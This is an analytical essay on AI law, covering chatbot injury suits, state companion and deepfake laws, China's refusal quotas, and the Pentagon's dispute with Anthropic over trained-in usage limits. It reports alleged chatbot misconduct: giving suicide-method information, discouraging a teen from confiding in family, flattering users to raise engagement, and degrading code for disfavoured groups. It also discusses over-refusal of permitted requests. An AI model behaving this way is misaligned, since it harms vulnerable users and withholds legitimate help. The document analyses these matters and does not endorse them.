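Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit, publish the results and notify applicants. Researchers led by Lucas Wright at Cornell checked 391 employers a few months later and found 18 published audits and 13 notices. Some of the others may not have used a covered tool, but outsiders couldn't tell because the law lets employers decide whether their software is covered. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's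 enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies.

A disclosure law does little if the city waits for complaints from people who don't know that software rejected them. Colorado's broader 2024 law set duties for both developers and users of AI in areas such as hiring and lending. A judge halted it after xAI objected on free-speech grounds, and the Justice Department sided with xAI, according to Frieth in *Judge Halts Colorado AI Law After First Amendment Challenge*.

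### Advice that injures

When an AI gives harmful advice, the user is often the victim. Punishing misuse can't deter someone who is ill, deluded or suicidal, and closing the account may only remove a chance to help.

Refusing to talk is a poor answer too. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. In these conversations, the model has to withhold dangerous details while it keeps the person talking and directs them to help. OpenAI reported that in its test of difficult conversations about self-harm, an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. The company has also acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken over long conversations.

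The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use, which forbid using the service for self-harm and require minors to have a parent's permission. In this case the usage policy failed to protect him and served mainly as OpenAI's defence against his family's lawsuit.

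Medical advice can do harm even when there is no crisis. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a suit by a Florida pastor who says ChatGPT gave him inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says he put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung's arteries. A doctor who gave that advice could lose their licence and face a malpractice suit. Chatbots aren't licensed, so patients need some other way to hold the companies that make them responsible.

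On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana filed separate suits under their consumer protection laws. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports their claims that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that the chatbot sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents. The states say OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports a further claim that the company made ChatGPT overly agreeable so that people would trust it and spend more time with it.

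Consumer protection law suits a state because the state can win by showing that a company deceived consumers or treated them unfairly, and it generally doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. The states want court orders that would change how ChatGPT works, along with penalties and damages, and some want limits on self-improving AI models. A use-side law about honest selling could therefore lead a court to limit what the model produces.

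OpenAI points to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. Many of the allegations may predate the version for teenagers that it introduced in August. The child-safety group Common Sense Media said in October that some of that version's protections don't work as intended. Suits of this kind can change products. In August, Meta settled claims by nearly every state by agreeing to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram.

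### Is a chatbot a defective product?

Families usually bring two sorts of claim. In a negligence claim, they have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict product liability, they have to show that a defect in the product caused the injury, even if the company took reasonable care. A design can count as defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and to show this, families often have to point to a safer design that the company could have used. A safer chatbot might check users' ages, alert a parent, or end role-play when a user mentions suicide.

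Courts have resisted applying this theory to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. A federal appeals court held that product liability covers the physical book but not the information in it. The court distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like instruments. A chatbot resembles the guide when it discusses mushrooms in general, but it resembles the chart when someone sends it a photo of a mushroom and asks whether to eat it.

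*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the leading case on chatbots. A Florida mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a character on the company's app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Reason's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*. Under that test a missing age check counts as a product defect, but a cruel message from the chatbot probably doesn't, even though the message may have caused the harm. A jury would struggle to separate the two.

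Character Technologies and Google, which was also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. According to AEI, the parties in the other cases, including Raine's, still dispute whether chatbots are products or services that deliver speech, and whether a plaintiff can prove that a chatbot caused a suicide when so many things contribute to one. Congress could settle the first dispute. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would apply product liability to AI systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

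Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* suggests that calling a chatbot a product could also weaken its maker's defence under Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. That defence is doubtful anyway, because the chatbot's maker supplies the words.

Product liability is harder to apply when the user attacks someone else. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. A company can foresee far more easily that some depressed users will ask about suicide than that a user will commit a particular crime.

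### Therapy, companions and false doctors

States have also written new rules, and they differ in whether they regulate the answer or the service:

| Law | What it requires of answers | What it requires of the service |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, AI therapy (2025) | Nothing from general chatbots | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy; they may use AI for administrative work but not to conduct the therapy |
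| Utah, mental-health chatbots (2025) | Nothing on the content of advice | Tell users that they are talking to AI; don't sell their health data |
| New York, AI companions (2025) | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to crisis services | Remind users regularly that the companion isn't human |
| California SB 243, companion chatbots (2026) | Follow a protocol against suicide content; limit sexual material for minors | Remind minors to take breaks; report on crisis referrals from 2027 |
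| California AB 489, posing as a clinician (2026) | Don't use words that imply the advice comes from a licensed professional | The same rule applies to advertising |

AB 489 is the narrowest control on output in the table. It lets a chatbot discuss a rash but not call itself a dermatologist, and a filter can check for that claim without knowing anything about the user. The law extends an old rule that pretending to be a doctor is an offence even if the advice is sound.

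The Illinois law has a bigger gap. It stops a company from selling an AI therapist, but people can still tell a general chatbot about their depression, and many do. The ban may also block useful products. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, researchers gave some of 210 adults with mental-health symptoms access to Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy. Symptoms of depression among those who used it fell by an average of 51%. The comparison group was on a waiting list, so some of the benefit may have come from attention of any kind, and staff monitored the messages. This is still better evidence than exists for the general chatbots that the law leaves unrestricted.

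The companion laws address the danger more directly, because they require a response when a user shows signs of crisis. California also lets an injured user sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Neither state has published evidence that its law reduces self-harm, and California's first reports aren't due until July 2027.

### Election deepfakes

By December 2025, 26 states had laws on deceptive political media, according to a legislative count that The Federalist (2026) cites. Most target the person who distributes a deepfake, so they regulate use, but courts have found several of them too broad.

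California's AB 2839 covered digitally altered recordings that would seem authentic to a reasonable person, if they showed a candidate doing or saying something the candidate had not done or said and were "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Anyone who received one could sue. Christopher Kohls, who had posted a parody of Kamala Harris with an AI imitation of her voice, challenged the law within a day of its signing. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck it down in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025).

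Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections, which California has a compelling interest in protecting. But the law treated speech differently according to its content and viewpoint, since it banned damaging fakes but allowed flattering ones. It therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to use the least restrictive means of achieving its aim. The law failed because California had narrower options, such as enforcing existing law on defamation, privacy and copyright, or supporting fact-checking. It could also confine a new law to provable falsehoods about when and how to vote, or to suits by candidates who suffered actual harm.

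The law allowed parody with a disclaimer. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case history from Kohls's lawyers, says the required label was too large to fit on his videos and quotes the judge's objection that compelled disclaimers would "kill the joke".

A companion law, AB 2655, would have made large platforms remove such posts when users reported them. Mendez blocked it too, ruling that it conflicted with Section 230, as The Washington Times (2025) reports. California has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026), FIRE and TechFreedom ask that court to uphold the ruling. The privacy group EPIC had defended AB 2839 before Mendez by comparing it to laws against impersonating officials and misusing a person's likeness, but conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly".

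In January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's law, which punished people who recklessly distributed deceptive election media without a prescribed disclaimer. She noted that defamation and fraud typically require actual harm, while Hawaii punished the risk of harm, according to the ruling excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). The state conceded that much of what it banned would already be defamation, and offered no evidence that existing law was inadequate. In September a judge blocked Montana from enforcing its law against one former legislator and the political committee he worked with, according to Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*. Minnesota's law has so far survived a Section 230 challenge from X, but the ruling left the First Amendment claim open, according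 to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

The best argument against relying on older law is that it works too slowly. The states' experts told both courts that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for corrections to catch up. A defamation suit can take years, so it may not be decided until after the winner has taken office. The candidate also has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth.

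The best-known American case gives some support to that worry. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. Within weeks, the Federal Communications Commission declared that a 1991 law on robocalls covers AI voices, and it later fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, $6 million. But in June 2025 a state jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. The FCC moved quickly because it already had a rule on robocalls and didn't need to judge the politics of the message.

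Older laws still seem better suited to most political fakes. The broad bans covered satire, and California struggled to say whether Kohls's video broke its law. The new rule with the strongest case is the ban Mendez suggested on false information about how to vote, because officials can check that information against the election calendar. Companies can go further because the First Amendment doesn't bind them. For example, a voice-cloning service can refuse to imitate any candidate during a campaign.

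### Is a chatbot's answer protected speech?

If the answer is yes, most laws that ban particular answers would face the same strict scrutiny as the election laws. Many injury suits would fail too. AEI expects that plaintiffs would have to meet the test for incitement, under which speech loses protection only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Plaintiffs could hardly ever meet that test, because a program's intentions are very hard to establish.

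Judge Conway wrote in *Garcia* that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* explains that she did let the company invoke its users' right to receive information. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis "cursory" and notes that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that she was wrong, because a chatbot replies to people in words. Reason adds that she couldn't avoid referring to the output as expression in her own opinion.

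The case against First Amendment protection for chatbot output starts from the claim that the output has no speaker, since nobody at the company chose the sentence that a particular boy read and the model has no constitutional rights. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, argues that companies should answer for the harm their chatbots' text causes. The widow of a man killed at Florida State University has told a federal court that the First Amendment can't shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

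Images raise the same dispute. Minnesota's ban on tools that make fake nudes limits what a model may generate, with fines of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on free-speech grounds. In September 2026 a district judge declined to suspend the law but called the constitutional issues "complex" (MPR News, 2026). An appeals court did put the law on hold, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. Neither ruling settles whether the images are protected speech.

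The strongest argument for protecting AI output rests on users' rights, because it doesn't depend on whether a machine can speak. A person who asks a chatbot about abortion or a foreign war has an interest in the answer, and a government that could forbid that answer because no human wrote it would have a powerful means of censorship. But protecting output doesn't require protecting everything about the product. A state can punish a company for lying about its safety tests, since misleading commercial claims get no protection, and a court could probably require an age check or a crisis alert without ruling on any idea. The eight states have a strong case against OpenAI's marketing, but a weaker one if they ask a judge to dictate ChatGPT's answers.

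Defamation shows that ordinary law can handle protected forms of speech without a special rule for AI. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT had falsely linked the radio host Mark Walters to embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it, and OpenAI had warned users about errors. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a court ordered Google to defend a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI. The harm a false statement does depends on who reads it and whether they believe it, so a claim that one sceptical reader dismisses could be ruinous if an employer believed it.

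### Copied words

Copyright law regulates both what AI produces and what people do with it. In January 2025 Anthropic agreed, in a court-approved deal with a group of music publishers, to keep its filters against reproducing song lyrics and to apply them to new models. That November a Munich court held OpenAI liable after ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of German songs in reply to simple prompts. The court rejected OpenAI's argument that the users who typed the prompts were responsible.

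Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers should take proportionate technical measures to keep a model from reproducing copyrighted training material, and should forbid infringing uses in their terms. Neither a filter nor an account ban will last for open-weight models, so their documentation should at least warn users against infringement.

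A filter can catch copied lyrics far more easily than a fraudulent invoice because it can compare the lyrics with a stored text. But the comparison doesn't show whether the person asking is a pirate, a critic who wants to quote a verse, or the songwriter, who has lost her copy. Copyright law allows the critic to quote a short passage and the songwriter to reproduce the whole song if she still owns the rights.

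## Who decides when governments and developers disagree about a model's limits?

Few people object when a music publisher and an AI company agree on a filter for song lyrics, but limits on what a model will write about politics or do for an army are more contentious, because whoever sets them decides for every user at once. In China the state sets many of these limits. In the United States the Trump administration has tried to stop developers and state legislatures from imposing some of them, and it has spent most of 2026 in court with Anthropic over two of them.

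### Refusal quotas in China

Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A service that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In early 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee set numerical thresholds for the assessment in a technical document, TC260-003. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it in November 2025 and kept the main thresholds. The standard is officially only a recommendation, but a company that wants to register has little choice but to meet it.

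The company writes three banks of questions and tests its model on a random sample from each:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions covering all 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

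The questions to refuse must cover 17 of the risks, nine of which are kinds of discrimination. The other eight include terrorism and pornography, which most developers anywhere would restrict, as well as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and damaging the country's image. Much of what a Chinese official would put in the last two categories is ordinary political argument in a democracy.

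A model has to refuse at least 285 of 300 forbidden questions and no more than 15 of 300 permitted ones. The sample is small enough that a model that would refuse only 93% of forbidden questions in the long run still passes about one time in ten. The company also writes its own questions, so it could write easy ones, although the Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials also test models with their own questions.

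The cap on refusing permitted questions is unusual, since American and European regulators set no limit on over-blocking. Without the cap, a company could pass by having its model decline to discuss politics. The permitted questions are close to the forbidden ones, like the "hard negatives" in Google's filter tests, because they must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes. The cap also forces a model to give state-approved answers about the political system, since it may neither refuse such questions nor criticise the system.

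### What the quotas do to Chinese models

For a 2026 study in PNAS Nexus, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu repeatedly put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate.

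Chinese models may refuse more often because they learn from Chinese websites, which are already censored. Pan and Xu tested this by asking the questions in English too. The Chinese models still refused far more often than the American ones, which suggests that developers added much of the censorship on purpose. The study can't show how much of it comes from the standard, because Chinese companies also answer to older censorship laws and to officials who can call them, and some of the models were several years old.

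Training a model to avoid political subjects may also unintentionally make it worse at other tasks. In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek's R1 on programming tasks and found serious security flaws in about 19% of the code it wrote. The figure rose to about 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. R1 often declined to write code at all for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. CrowdStrike thought the flaws were probably a side effect of political training, not sabotage. Whatever the cause, a programmer building a website for a Tibetan charity could get worse code without knowing why.

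Because DeepSeek published R1's weights, other people can undo the training. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version retrained to answer questions on about 300 subjects that Chinese censors restrict. China's quotas therefore constrain hosted services in China much more than they constrain foreigners who download a model.

### The federal clause on refusals

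American procurement policy has moved in the opposite direction. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies not to buy AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas", and the White House budget office issued guidance in December. The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's buying, then drafted a clause for AI contracts.

The March version of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have licensed the government to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". Under it, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's own policies. But the vendor would not have had to retrain the model or change its weights, which would have removed much of the rule's effect. Even if the vendor dropped its usage policy and turned off its output filters, the model would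 still refuse whatever it had learned to refuse.

The draft also set the government's own limits on the system, which had to be truthful, neutral and nonpartisan and could not favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". The government could test this with benchmarks it did not have to disclose, and a vendor that lost its contract for failing to comply would pay the reasonable cost of removing the system. Unlike the Chinese standard, the clause applied only to what the government buys. It would still have put some pressure on companies to change their public models, because a company may not want to maintain separate versions for officials and the public.

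After industry objected, GSA published a narrower draft in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the government's licence now covers only the purposes in the contract and the product's commercially available features. That seems to allow a vendor's ordinary refusals. The draft keeps the duty to follow "unbiased AI principles" but drops the reference to diversity. A vendor now gets written notice, an explanation and a chance to fix the problem before it owes anything. GSA took comments on this draft until early August.

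A second order, from December 2025, told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, including any that require models to alter "truthful outputs". It also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when laws of that last kind conflict with the federal ban on deceptive practices. The theory is that a developer deceives its customers if a state makes it replace an accurate answer with an inaccurate one.

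This makes sense for a factual question, such as who won an election. But the order's main example, Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, mostly concerns predictions. If hiring software gives an applicant 71 out of 100, the score is a guess about future performance, and correcting it for bias may make it more accurate. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, since that takes a court ruling or an act of Congress. Congress has not passed the override the administration wants, but a judge has halted the Colorado law.

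### Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use AI models without being bound by vendors' policies, and was prepared to punish a company that refused. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive hacking, but not for "mass surveillance of Americans" or "lethal autonomous warfare", which broadly means weapons that kill without a human decision.

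Both limits were promises in a contract. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or stop a prohibited use. Its monitoring software recorded risk scores, but only the government's side could read them. Ordinary customers have their use logged and can lose their accounts if they break a usage policy, but neither applied to the Pentagon.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that "any lawful use" language go into every AI contract.

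Two incidents increased the Pentagon's distrust. Michael says that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. Later an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a small news site's account of the appeal ruling, says press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection to that use.

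On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on the 27th. If Anthropic refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the military. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is indispensable. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

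Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter the same day.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had made the two designations under different statutes, so Anthropic challenged one before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco and the other before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The D.C. Circuit has exclusive power to review that second designation.

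| | San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Free speech | Illegal retaliation for criticism | No retaliation; the contract term was the reason |
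| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin found that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor but had no lawful basis for its other actions against Anthropic. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could access deployed systems, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining argument was that it didn't trust Anthropic, largely because of the company's statements in the press. Lin thought officials had undermined that argument by continuing to negotiate a contract after the designation and later discussing working with Anthropic on Mythos. She also struck down Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

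The appeal judges deferred much more to the Pentagon. In April they had refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war. In September the majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of her statute, but found the 2018 law broader. They accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but in their view the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a term the Pentagon considered essential, and would not have objected to the advocacy alone.

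Lin's evidence of retaliation is hard to dismiss, since Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "ideology" in his announcement. The appeal court's explanation also fits the facts, because the Pentagon had worked with the outspoken company for over a year before the negotiations failed. Both motives were probably present, and retaliation law is hard to apply when motives are mixed.

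### Why training counted as a supply risk

Michael's original memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. But the evidence showed that a deployed Claude model is a fixed file, and that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a copy on the Pentagon's systems.

The majority relied on the plain wording of the 2018 law, which covers the risk that somebody will manipulate a product's design or operation to deny its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, explains that the judges gave both verbs their dictionary meanings. To manipulate is to skilfully arrange or control something, and to deny is to decline to grant it. Under these definitions, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks does both, even if it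 tells the customer. The court wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

Training mattered because the Pentagon has to keep replacing its models. It could test one version of Claude and keep using it, but the court said the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Every new version comes with whatever limits Anthropic has trained into it. The disputed contract terms showed which military uses Anthropic wanted to prevent, and training let Anthropic prevent them without access to the Pentagon's computers.

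Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Such cases gave some support to the court majority's worry that the same thing could happen in combat. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

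The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations, and Lin found nothing in the record to explain why this wasn't enough. The majority has a partial answer, which is that tests cover only the prompts testers think of and so could miss a rare refusal.

The larger difficulty is that every developer shapes its models through training, so if that is the risk, it applies equally to OpenAI and Google. Anthropic differed only in stating its limits openly and declining to drop them. A vendor that signed the Pentagon's term and quietly trained its model to refuse would be more dangerous, and anyone applying this reasoning would be less likely to catch it.

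Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She read "manipulate" alongside the nearby statutory terms "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate, deceptive subversion, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

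On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Its petition, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and complains that an American company got less warning than the law gives alleged foreign terrorist organisations. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argues that what Congress said about the 2018 law contradicts the majority's dictionary reading. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The designation stays in force in the meantime.

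### The case for leaving lawful use to the state

Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain one, but nobody elected Amodei. A company that can decide which lawful operations its product will support has a share of military policy without any of that accountability. The majority put this in constitutional terms, saying that the President and the Secretary of War must decide how to "balance the competing risks". A company with worse judgement than Anthropic's could claim the same power and, for instance, refuse to let its model help defend an ally it disliked.

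Commanders also need to know beforehand what their tools will do. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company taking the contract and keeping control over lawful uses. The developer might also add limits later. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer told the appeal judges there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". There is some support for this concern, since Anthropic changed the cybersecurity limits on its public models several times in 2026.

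Supporters of state control add that the law already restricts both disputed uses. The Fourth Amendment limits searches, and a Pentagon directive calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force. This is the weakest part of their case, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, and agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers that they would otherwise have needed a warrant to get. A model that combines millions of such records could produce something close to mass surveillance without any step being clearly illegal.

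### The case for a vendor's right to refuse

The developer knows more than its customer about where a model fails, which in Shavell's analysis is a reason to let the developer's judgement count. Amodei's argument about weapons relied mainly on this kind of knowledge, and Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" in their meeting. A developer that refuses on these grounds is not taking command of the army, any more than an engineer who refuses to certify a bridge for tanks. The surveillance limit is different because it depends on a view about civil liberties as well as on how well Claude works, and the company's expertise gives it less authority on civil liberties.

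A refusal also does the state little harm while it can buy from other companies. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised these concerns, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The argument would weaken if only two or three companies made capable models and all of them kept the same limit, because their policy would then restrict the government much as a law would, without a legislature having passed it.

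The Pentagon has a good reason to keep Claude out of its contractors' military systems as well as its own, because it may not know which model a subcontractor has built into a targeting program. An ordinary contract requirement could keep Claude out of those systems. The supply chain label goes much further, and Anthropic says the blacklisting has lost it billions of dollars in business. A government that can do this to a company for refusing to change its terms can influence the limits of every model whose maker wants federal work, including the models the public uses.

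The US government may not use its power over developers' limits consistently. In June, three months after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for limits it considered too strict, a Commerce Department export order took two of the company's models offline because officials considered a safeguard too weak. Without published criteria, developers can't plan for a government that objects both to limits it considers too strict and to limits it considers too weak.

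Neither court decided whether the Pentagon should use AI to kill without a human decision or to assemble files on millions of Americans. Congress could decide both questions by statute, which would bind the Pentagon whichever company held the contract. A vendor would then no longer have to risk its business to keep the limits in place.
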